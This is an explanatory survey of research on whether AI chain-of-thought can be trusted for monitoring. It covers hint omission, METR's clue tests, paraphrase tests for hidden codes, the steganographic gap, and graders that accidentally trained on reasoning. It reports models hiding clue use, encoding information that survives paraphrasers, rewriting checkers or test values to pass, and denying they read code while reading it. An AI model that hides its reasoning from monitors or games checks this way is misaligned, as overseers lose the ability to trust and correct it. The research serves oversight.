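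The paper's argument is strongest when someone needs to know the real reason for a decision. It gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies the cyclist as a road sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed that reasoning would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification. A doctor who checks a model's diagnosis against its stated reasons faces the same risk.

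It is weaker as an argument against monitoring, which needs only a sign of trouble, not a full account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues recommend against treating the chain of thought as *sufficient* evidence. They also discuss the view that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, in which case its faithfulness would have to be judged task by task. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the joint statement in favour of monitoring, which is compatible with the paper's recommendation.

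### Depending on the text and reflecting the process

Much of the dispute depends on what "faithful" means. The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, separates two questions that the word covers. The first is whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which researchers can test by altering the text. The second is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the answer, which nobody can yet measure directly.

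Neither property implies the other. Post-hoc reasoning can be an accurate report of information the model already had, even though the answer didn't depend on the reasoning text. An answer can also depend on the text through a hidden code, even though the reason stated in the text is a different one.

The essay illustrates the first case with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". You get your voice back and must finish the sentence. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but a test of whether answers follow from the text would record you as unfaithful. The 2023 tests with inserted mistakes put models in much the same position.

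The table sets out the combinations, with the effect that an accurate paraphraser would have on each.

| Does the answer depend on the text? | Does the text reflect the process? | Example | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Working out a long multiplication in writing | The answer stays the same |
| No | Yes | Correctly explaining an answer that the model already knew | The answer stays the same |
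| Yes | No | A harmless argument with a code in its wording | The answer may get worse |
| No | No | An invented justification for a hinted answer | The answer stays the same |

Real cases can fall between the rows. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still pass on its influence. Let *x* be a question and *c* the reasoning that a model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the same question with a hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning that follows. If *p* is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer, the hint has two effects, each averaged over many questions:

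direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, along with reasoning that the model wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor as the hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for all three models and all three sets of questions, so the hint affected the answer at least partly through the written reasoning.

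Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are due to incomplete reporting. When one model reasoned 16 times about the same question, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the professor came close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and the extra attempts made little difference for two subtler kinds of hint. These results are only modestly reassuring for monitoring, because a monitor has to judge the one attempt that the agent acted on. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model.

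### METR's test with harder clues

If models leave out hints because they can use them without thinking, a hint that takes work to understand should leave traces in their reasoning. METR tested this prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The design of METR's study differed from Anthropic's in several ways.

1. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten.
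2. It wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some stated the number outright. Others required a calculation, such as a note in a software log that gave the expected answer as the length of a certain phrase plus 4,002.
3. It measured how often each model could solve each clue immediately, without writing anything. It called a clue trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and said that a clue required reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.
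4. Left to themselves, the models often ignored the clues and struggled with the mathematics. METR therefore used a rather artificial prompt that presented the mathematics problem as unsolvable and the clue as the problem to solve.

The three kinds of clue that METR copied from Anthropic turned out to be trivial for every model. This may resolve an apparent contradiction between the studies, since Anthropic found that models mentioned clues less often on harder questions, while METR expected models to be more open about harder clues. On a hard question, a trivial clue is especially useful and a model can use it without working anything out, whereas a model has to work out a hard clue in its written reasoning.

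METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict one, like Anthropic's, required the model to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed one, the reasoning also passed if it showed every major step of the working. For example, suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then asks what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

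The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues, but they almost never failed by the relaxed standard when a clue required reasoning. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and in those it may have solved the mathematics problem without using the clue.

The most relevant result for oversight came from testing whether a separate detector, OpenAI's o3, could tell when a run had used a clue. The detector had the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It caught about 99% even when the models could use the clue without reasoning about it. Professional testers spent 119 hours writing prompts meant to make the models hide their use of clues, but none produced reasoning that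 reliably evaded the detector.

The figure for trivial clues is probably high partly because of the choice of task. Even though the reasoning often didn't mention the clues, it's easy to notice a missing solution when a model can't solve a problem and suddenly states the right number. This is harder to notice on a multiple-choice question, because a model can produce a passable argument for any of four options. The detector's success would also be harder to repeat if the model were recommending which of two similar candidates to hire, since either choice is easy to defend.

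METR gives other reasons for caution. The runs involved only about a hundred clues, many of them built from the same templates. The runs with clues and the honest runs used different prompts, and odd prompts can produce odd reasoning that is easy to spot. The detector also only had to look for a clue, while a monitor in ordinary use may have to look for many kinds of misconduct. METR used only prompting, not training, to try to make the models conceal things. It describes the detector as a proof of concept.

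The study does support a narrower claim well, that when a model in 2025 could not do something without writing, its text almost always contained the working. Like the signatories of the joint statement, METR expects this to hold for many of the worst kinds of misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage. It does not expect it to hold for simple kinds, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reading a CV, flattering a user, or behaving slightly differently in a test. Developers can sometimes make a simple misdeed difficult. For example, a model may be able to lie without thinking, but if developers question two copies of it separately, the copies have to coordinate their lies.

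As models improve, more tasks become simple for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 had to write out reasoning to use METR's clues, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. The percentages from Anthropic and METR also come from 2025 models. Hard tasks may still leave traces in later models' reasoning, but each new model has to be tested to find out which tasks are hard for it.

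### What a paraphraser can't supply

Omission and encoding call for different remedies, because rewording can break a code but can't restore what the model never wrote. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, make a similar division and propose a separate measurement for each way in which reasoning can fail. Rewording is their test for encoding only. They compute

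Para = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and *p*′ is the probability that it gives the same answer after a paraphrase. If both are 0.9, the score is 0, which counts as healthy. If the paraphrase lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is about −0.91, which suggests that the model was relying on the exact wording. To find reasoning that the answer doesn't need, Liu and colleagues use another measurement, which compares the answer with and without any reasoning.

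The argument against fish, like the 2023 argument about the oil spill, would probably lead to the same answer after rewording. A good score is therefore no evidence of whether the reasoning left out the hint.

A simple principle of information theory explains why rewording can't repair the omission. If a paraphraser receives only the reasoning *z* and returns *z*′, then for any hint *h*

I(h; z′) ≤ I(h; z),

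where *I* is the amount of information that a text carries about the hint. Rewriting can lose such information but can't create it. A paraphraser that also receives the question, like the context-aware one of 2023, could see the hint there and add a sentence about it. But it would only be guessing that the hint had influenced the answer, and the monitor could read the question for itself.

Putting the paraphraser inside the training loop wouldn't have changed much in Anthropic's cheating experiment either. The model would still have seen the hint in the question when it chose its answer, so it would have earned the same reward whatever happened to its reasoning. Developers could hide the question from the model that writes the final answer, so that it sees only the reworded reasoning. Even then, an argument that fish causes cancer would be enough to lead it to the hinted answer. The indirect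 effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured works this way.

Paraphrasing can help more on hard tasks, where METR found that models wrote out their working and the main danger is that training will make it unreadable. METR suggests training on paraphrased reasoning as a possible way to keep the text's meaning plain.

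## 2025 and 2026: Testing the paraphrase idea on reasoning models

The paraphrasing tests of 2023 used short chains of thought from a chat model. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) tested the idea on a reasoning model, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Scratchpad" is Anthropic's word for the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning has shaped how such a model reasons, which gives it more opportunity to develop a hidden code.

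The most direct check would be to reword each paragraph as the model writes it and see whether its answers get worse. Roger explored this and found that the interruptions themselves seemed to make the answers worse. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. A drop after rewording could therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than from disrupting a code hidden in the wording, so Roger reworded training data instead.

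### Training on originals and on paraphrases

The test had four steps.

1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought in which the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased each of them. Its instructions included rules for standardising the style, and it chose its words partly at random.
3. Roger took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned from a large body of text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. One copy learned to imitate the original chains of thought, and another learned to imitate the paraphrases.
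4. Each copy answered 1,500 MATH questions on its own, with no paraphraser involved. The score was the share it got right on the first attempt.

If reinforcement learning had taught Claude a code, the first copy could learn it by imitation, but the second would never see it, provided the paraphraser had removed it. If the code had helped Claude perform better, the second copy should score lower than the first.

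The two scores were very close. Roger's later calculations imply that the copy trained on paraphrases scored about 1.4 percentage points lower, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. Base models trained to answer with an empty chain of thought, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. The benefit therefore came from the text's content and not just from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

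Chance alone could produce a gap of 1.4 points. With 1,500 questions and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/1500), which is about 1 point when *p* is 80% and never more than 1.3. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, so the gap is roughly one standard error. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both copies answered the same questions.

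Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They scored much lower overall, but again it made little difference whether they had learned from originals or paraphrases. Roger also tried a cruder way to break a code, deleting words at random. Deleting 5% of the words slightly lowered the score of one of the weaker models, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop was about the same for originals and paraphrases, so it was probably due more to the difficulty of learning from damaged text than to the loss of a code.

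### Why paraphrasing in chunks is stricter

A paraphraser that reads a whole chain of thought may change its style consistently and so preserve a code. Suppose a model writes an equation after every numbered list and something else after every bulleted list. If the paraphraser swaps the two kinds of list, the code survives, and a newly trained model can learn it. A commenter on Roger's post raised this problem. Roger replied that the paraphraser was more likely to use one kind of list throughout or to choose at random, either of which would break the link, but agreed that it was unclear how much of the original pattern remained.

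Roger therefore also cut the chains of thought into chunks and had the paraphraser rewrite each one separately. This made the style less consistent across the text, so a pattern connecting distant parts is less likely to survive.

Models trained on the chunked paraphrases scored slightly lower than those trained on whole paraphrases. Roger thought the difference was real because it appeared with several base models. Chunking may have broken a little more of a code, or the chunked paraphrases' uneven style may have been harder to imitate. The comparison is also inexact because Roger filtered only the whole paraphrases, removing the roughly 10% of cases in which the new text was over 25% longer or shorter than the original. According to Roger, a fully comparable test would have made chunking look slightly worse.

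### How much hidden reasoning the result allows

Nobody knows what share of a possible code the paraphraser removed. Roger's argument is that the share need not be large for the result to be reassuring. Let *g* be the gap between the two scores and *b* the share of the code that paraphrasing destroys. If the benefit of the code shrinks in proportion to the damage, its full benefit is

E = g / b.

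Based on the paraphrases, Roger would have been very surprised if *b* was below 20%. If *b* is at least 20%, a gap of 1.4 points means a benefit of at most 7 points, a small part of the 50 or more that reasoning adds. A gap of 5 points would allow a benefit of up to 25 points, and Roger wrote that such a result for a future model would be very concerning.

Proportional damage is a strong assumption, because a code that repeats its message several times could lose a fifth of its signals and still deliver the whole message. The gap would then be zero however useful the code was. Roger was also concerned that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points. If so, a model could do much of its thinking out of sight with little effect on this comparison.

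The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason well from text that a weaker model has reworded. It does not show what happens when a paraphraser rewords a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, because the chains of thought came from a model trained without one. A commenter suggested training Claude to solve problems while a paraphraser keeps intervening. Roger worried that in experiments of this kind, the model might learn a paraphrased version of the code.

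### Anthropic's use of the test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a section on ruling out encoded content. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, Anthropic applied Roger's procedure to the new model. This time it used 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, with new instructions because the old paraphraser had tended to copy large pieces of the original. It tested the two copies on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The scores were very similar. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its chain of thought on mathematics tasks.

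Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on an unfinished version of the model, taken after most of the reinforcement learning was done. Anthropic expected similar results from the finished model, since a code would probably emerge gradually.

Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Mythos Preview later in 2026, with 9,000 transcripts, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark. The scores were again very similar. In this system card, Anthropic adds a warning that the model may not always write down what a monitor would need, even though it probably does not use a code.

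Hardly any of Opus 4.6's mathematical reasoning seems to have been encoded, but its reasoning revealed much less than its predecessor's in a separate test described in the Opus 4.6 card. In that test, the model had to carry out a secret side task without looking suspicious. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time.

Two later Anthropic system cards list no section on encoded content. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a section on chain-of-thought monitorability and describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no section on either subject. Denser text makes a test that separates plain meaning from wording more valuable, though such text isn't necessarily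 encoded.

### Equal scores have two explanations

In 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* set out the main objection to the test. The test alone can't show whether equal scores mean that the original text contained no useful code, or that the code survived paraphrasing and both copies learned it.

To find out how easily a code survives, the researchers planted some, using artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality determined the decision. They trained a model to write summaries that encoded nationality without mentioning it, and to recover the decision from such a summary. With the code, the model was always right, while a reader who knew only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

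They then had another language model paraphrase the summaries in two ways. The mild paraphraser used instructions adapted from Roger's, and the strong paraphraser was told to disrupt every place where a message might be hidden. The table shows how often the model still recovered the right decision, with two codes of each kind.

| Where the code was | Original summary | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase |
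|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% for both | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Choice of words or grammar | 100% for both | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% for both | 100% for both | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser reduced only one of the six codes to chance. The strong one disrupted all four codes that relied on layout and wording, but it also damaged the content. A language model compared samples of summaries with their paraphrases and rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the strong one.

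Neither had much effect on the codes carried by meaning, which, like euphemisms, survive any accurate paraphrase. Roger also acknowledged this limitation, but guessed that current models use these codes as little as they use codes in the wording.

A lower score would also be ambiguous, as it is when developers reword a model's reasoning during use. A change of style can even raise the score. *Shape of Thought* reports that when a language model paraphrased human-written reasoning, bringing it closer to the style of the model being trained, the trained model did better. In Roger's test, a similar improvement could hide the loss of a code.

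The two copies would also do equally well if Claude was using a code that the base model failed to learn. Roger thought this unlikely because the copy trained on the originals performed almost as well as the model that had written them, leaving only a small gap that an unlearned code could explain.

The loan experiment shows that a paraphraser can miss a code, but it does not show that Anthropic's paraphraser missed one. The researchers taught their model each code from clean examples, and a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to break. Loan summaries also probably offer more ways than mathematics to hide a code in the meaning of the text. Anthropic had replaced Roger's original instructions before it tested Opus 4.6, so the mild paraphraser's failures may not apply to the newer one. But Anthropic did not report testing the newer paraphraser on a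 known code, so the Opus 4.6 result is only moderate evidence that Claude's reasoning contains no hidden code.

### Measuring what only the model can use

The researchers propose a different measure, called the steganographic gap. It compares how much a text helps a receiver, which may know the code, with how much it helps the sentinel, a similar but trusted model that does not. For a chain of thought, the receiver is the model that wrote it.

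Let *x* be a question with a known answer, and *z* the chain of thought. Let *A*(*x*) be the highest accuracy a reader can reach from the question alone, and *A*(*x*, *z*) the highest it can reach with the chain of thought as well. For each reader, the useful information in the text is

I = A(x, z) − A(x),

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the share of the benefit that the sentinel misses. For example, suppose both readers are right 40% of the time from the question alone. With the chain of thought, the receiver reaches 90% and the sentinel 60%. The text adds 50 points to the receiver's accuracy and 20 to the sentinel's, so Δ is 30 points and the sentinel misses 30/50, or 60%, of the benefit.

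The researchers tried this measure on the coin-flipping task with a model they had trained to reason in private codewords. A sentinel that had learned none of the codewords missed 92% of the benefit, and one that had learned half of them missed 29%. Another sentinel, reading a simpler code, lacked the same number of words as the second but missed 70%. The measure therefore captures how well a particular sentinel handles unfamiliar words, which counting those words would not show.

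The gap can also be positive when there is no code, if the sentinel is less capable or is unfamiliar with the style. For one of the layout codes in the loan experiment, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time. When the researchers had it rewrite the summary in its own style before deciding, it reached 65%, so much of the apparent gap had come from the unfamiliar format. They recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. A model could also deliberately reduce the gap by acting as if its own text helped it less than it did.

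The result also depends on the question asked. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in solutions to school mathematics problems but kept the numbers unchanged. The sentinel could still work out the answers, so the gap was near zero. But the gap was large for detecting remarks the researchers had inserted into some of the solutions, such as "I am in evaluation mode". Anthropic's tests on Claude used only mathematics scores, so they would not have detected a code that carried information about something other than the mathematics.

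### A control for the paraphraser

One way to check whether a paraphraser works is to measure the steganographic gap, which should disappear if paraphrasing removes the code. In the loan experiment, the gap for one layout code was 52 points before paraphrasing, 51 after the mild paraphraser and 13 after the strong one. For one code carried by the text's meaning, the gap stayed between 28 and 30 points throughout.

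A control for Anthropic's test could build on this idea.

1. Train a version of the model to depend on a known code when it solves mathematics problems.
2. Put its chains of thought through the same paraphraser, train base models on the originals and the paraphrases, and compare their scores.
3. Do the same with chains of thought from a model that has no code, to measure how much rewording costs by itself.

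Suppose the known code adds 20 points. If paraphrasing it lowers the score by 18 points and paraphrasing the code-free text lowers it by 1, the test can detect codes of that kind, and equal scores for Claude are informative. If the score barely falls in either case, equal scores for Claude provide little information. The loan experiment covers part of this check, since it put known codes through a paraphraser but did not train new models on the paraphrased text.

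Developers would have to repeat the control for different kinds of code, and it can't cover a kind that nobody has thought of. For codes carried by the meaning of the reasoning, they would have to rely on sentinels or on monitors that compare the reasoning with what the model does.

### Ways in which paraphrasing could harm monitoring

The tests above measure whether paraphrasing hurts the model's performance. Paraphrasing could make monitoring harder even if it doesn't hurt performance, because a monitor may need details that the model can do without.

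The loan experiment provides indirect evidence that a paraphraser can soften wording that would make a monitor suspicious. The researchers put 2,000 summaries without a code through the strong paraphraser and gave them to a model that decided whether to approve each loan. The model's accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should be approved, but fell from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected. The paraphraser had blurred or dropped warning signs such as high expenses. None of these studies checked whether a paraphraser does the same to a coding agent's plan to cheat.

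The best documented harm of paraphrasing is lost or distorted detail. The strong paraphraser replaced an exact sum of $11,457 with "more than $11,000". In another summary, it described annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, a twelvefold error. In an agent's chain of thought, an error like this could lead the agent to take the wrong action. A monitor given only the paraphrase might also lack the one file name or account number that showed what the agent was doing.

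The examples Roger published show a subtler change. In one, Claude had correctly worked out the value of a trigonometric function and wrote, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase begins "This is wrong" before proposing to double-check, which turns Claude's caution into a claim that the answer was wrong. If a model then gave the same answer to a user, a monitor that read the paraphrase could conclude that the model had knowingly given a false answer. Some of the monitor's flags on OpenAI's o1 depended on this kind of evidence.

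The copy trained on such paraphrases also used the phrase. On the same problem, it found the correct coordinates, wrote "This is wrong", and then gave an incorrect argument that one of them had to be negative. A single example can't establish that the paraphraser's style caused the mistake.

Strange words in a chain of thought may be harmless leftovers from training or early signs of a code, and someone who notices them can investigate. A paraphraser that turns them into ordinary English removes this warning sign. None of these studies measured how much losing it would weaken monitoring.

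A model trained to reword its own reasoning might also learn a skill it could later use to hide thoughts from a monitor. With a separate, frozen paraphraser, the model never practises rewording, although it may still adapt what it writes. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, though researchers have since measured how far models can control their reasoning on request.

Roger's experiment shows that imitation easily changes the style of a model's reasoning. After training on 10,000 examples, the new copies wrote in the paraphraser's style on their own, using stock headings such as "Doing vector subtraction". It is less clear whether imitation also makes a model less open. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may have mentioned its side tasks less often partly because its early training included reasoning text written by previous models. If so, training on paraphrases could have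 a similar effect, since it also teaches a model to imitate prepared reasoning.

A paraphraser can also help a monitor. In the coin task used to study the steganographic gap, researchers trained a small paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by translating the code into information the sentinel could use, rather than deleting it. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers correct and unchanged reduced the gap much less. However, the task was simple, the code was known, and the training relied on having the right answers.

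### Giving the monitor both versions

Sheffield and colleagues suggest that people sometimes read the original text. This could become a rule that monitors always receive both versions. The monitor would see the blunt wording, exact figures and odd phrases that the paraphraser had removed. It would also need the paraphrase, because the model read that version before it continued. For example, if the paraphraser changed an annual figure to a monthly one and the agent then used it, the agent would look careless or deceptive to a monitor that had only the original. A monitor with both texts would see that the paraphraser had made the error.

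This would require more reading and new thresholds. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs when it reads either version alone, and the system raises an alarm if either version is flagged. If the mistakes were independent, the false positive rate would rise to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. In practice the texts are so similar that many of the mistakes would coincide, and the rate would be between 5% and 10%. Developers could lower it again with a stricter threshold, but they would lose some of the extra detections.

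Keeping the original reasoning is most useful when paraphrasing is what makes it harder to monitor. It can't restore what the model has stopped writing because of its training. If developers train a model on paraphrases, as in Roger's experiment, the new model writes in the paraphraser's style from the start, so there is no blunter original to give the monitor.

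## Late 2025 to October 2026: Training pressure that reached the reasoning unintentionally

Developers who intend to score only a model's answers can still put training pressure on its chain of thought. Scores for the answers can change the reasoning too, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discovered training runs in which graders read reasoning they should not have seen.

### Grading only the answer

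After OpenAI found that penalising a model's thoughts taught it to hide them, its researchers proposed training only against monitors that see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, shows two ways this can still lead to obfuscated reasoning.

Training a model to write safe-looking answers can affect its reasoning through the model's weights, because the model may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Kokotajlo's two-model design was meant to solve this problem. The training can also affect the reasoning through the text. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer, so rewarding such answers also reinforces the reasoning that came before them.

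The postage agent can illustrate how pressure spreads through the text (the figures are again invented). Suppose the agent changes the test's expected value in every attempt and earns 1 point each time because the tests pass. It then writes a short report for the user, and a monitor that reads only the report deducts 1 point if the report discloses the change. In half of the attempts, the agent states the plan bluntly in its reasoning, and 80% of the reports that follow disclose the change. In the other half, the agent writes in its reasoning only that the test needs updating, and 20% of the reports disclose the change.

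For reasoning *z*, the average reward is

E[R | z] = 1 − P(the report admits it | z).

Blunt reasoning therefore receives an average reward of 0.2, and vague reasoning receives 0.8. Training makes vague reasoning more common even though no grader reads the reasoning, and the agent still tampers with the test every time.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025, posting under forum usernames), an early account of the work, tested the effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model a puzzle about which objects set off a detector and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer or the brief explanation that went with it. In some runs, the word also disappeared from the reasoning, where it carried no penalty.

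Losing one word does little harm, since a reader could follow the same reasoning about a "sensor". Another experiment was closer to real cheating. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros, and could run commands in a folder that contained the program for checking its answer. The researchers had shifted the stored answer by a random amount, so the model could pass only by looking up that answer or rewriting the checker. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in its output, the phrase almost vanished from its reasoning, but the model still read the variable of that name and passed as often as before.

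The researchers then replaced the forbidden phrase with a language-model judge that penalised any talk of reading the checker's code. The judge was given only the model's explanation of each command, not the reasoning or the commands themselves. The reasoning still mentioned the code less often as a result. The average pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, and in most attempts the model wrote that it couldn't read the code while reading it in the same turn. One longer run, with 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, reached a pass rate of 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, and its reasoning contained almost no talk of reading the code. The gap in pass rate may therefore shrink with more training.

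The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this kind of cheating takes little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn tricks specific to that task. The researchers answered that they had not needed to search hard for the effect. Shah's objection still limits how far the result applies to difficult misbehaviour, because a model that needs written steps to misbehave can't leave them out.

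### Keeping the penalty on the answer

The ICLR paper offers a remedy for each way that pressure can spread. To stop it spreading through the weights, the researchers have one model (the "mind") write the reasoning and another (the "face") write the answer, as Kokotajlo had suggested. To stop it spreading through the text, they use reward targeting, which applies the penalty for a bad-looking answer only to the answer's tokens and trains the reasoning tokens only on whether the model completed the task.

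With reward targeting, blunt and vague reasoning would both earn 1 point in the postage example, so training would not favour vagueness. The agent would still learn to leave the change out of its reports, but a monitor could read about it in the reasoning.

The remedies complement each other. If developers split the model but not the reward, the mind still gets a higher reward for vague reasoning. In the detector puzzle, a simple version of the split kept the word in the reasoning in some runs but not in others. If developers target the reward but keep a single model, the habits it learns in writing reports may spread to its reasoning. According to the ICLR paper, its remedies improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance, compared with ordinary training.

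A penalty that has nothing to do with looking safe may also affect the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. In one run, training also penalised the model for drifting from its original word probabilities, and its reasoning stopped matching its cheating. In a run without this penalty, the reasoning remained faithful. A possible explanation is that a model told not to cheat would seldom have written "I will cheat anyway" before training, so the penalty discourages it from writing that. The difference between two runs is only weak evidence, but developers use this penalty widely and for unrelated reasons.

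### Graders that saw too much

A software error can expose the model's reasoning directly to the grader. Reinforcement learning for a large model uses many kinds of tasks, each with code that sends the model's work to a grader. If that code sends the whole transcript instead of just the answer, the grader can reward or punish the reasoning.

Anthropic repeatedly exposed its models' reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did this in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided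 whether to prevent this.

Opus 4.6 is the model that mentioned its secret side tasks much less often than its predecessor. The exposure could have contributed, but Ryan Greenblatt guesses in the article that such accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate their thinking from their answers and sometimes think in the answer. Training on answers would then also affect the reasoning, much as it did in the small model that solved puzzles.

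Errors of this kind can take little effort to find. Redwood Research thinks that someone who read exactly what the grader received in 100 random attempts would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of attempts. The chance that none of the 100 would contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Someone reading 100 attempts would miss an error that affects 1.5% of attempts about 22% of the time, and one that affects 0.01% of attempts about 99% of the time. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

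The article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's review of the disclosure, OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan past runs. OpenAI found that language models acting as graders had seen the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

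OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a general monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

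In further experiments, OpenAI graded the reasoning on purpose to find out how much training it takes to change it. All but one of the experiments involved more attempts with graded reasoning than any released model's training had, yet none changed the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

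### What Redwood accepted, and what it doubted

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models. The tests would have revealed a large effect, and the reviewer's doubts are about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

One problem is that the comparison between graders could miss a small effect. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had only slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If those two disagree 3% of the time, for example, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the scores. The reviewer asked for a more sensitive measure, the average difference in reward with and without access to the reasoning, divided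 by how much rewards normally vary.

A small effect on each score could add up over a long training run. The reviewer assumes that halving the influence of the reasoning on the reward has about the same effect as halving the number of attempts. The reviewer then imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were exposed and seeing the reasoning mattered in 1% of those cases, the affected text comes to

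10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹ tokens.

That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the amount but treats it as a commercial secret.

The general monitorability score could also miss a change in one rare kind of remark. In the reviewer's hypothetical, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's own multiplication gives ten times as many), and the grader lowers its score only in those. Over time the model would stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle whether this would happen, because training may change a confident tone and a rare confession at very different speeds.

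The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such remarks. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model trying to do damage, because its reasoning about the harmful action would be visible. The suppression would instead hide early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models could also learn to leave out such remarks, because OpenAI trains some of them partly on the output of earlier ones.

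Outsiders cannot verify some of OpenAI's reassurances. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Before publishing, they added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. The reviewer found the disclosure reasonable for a reader who assumes the missing information favours OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects selective reporting.

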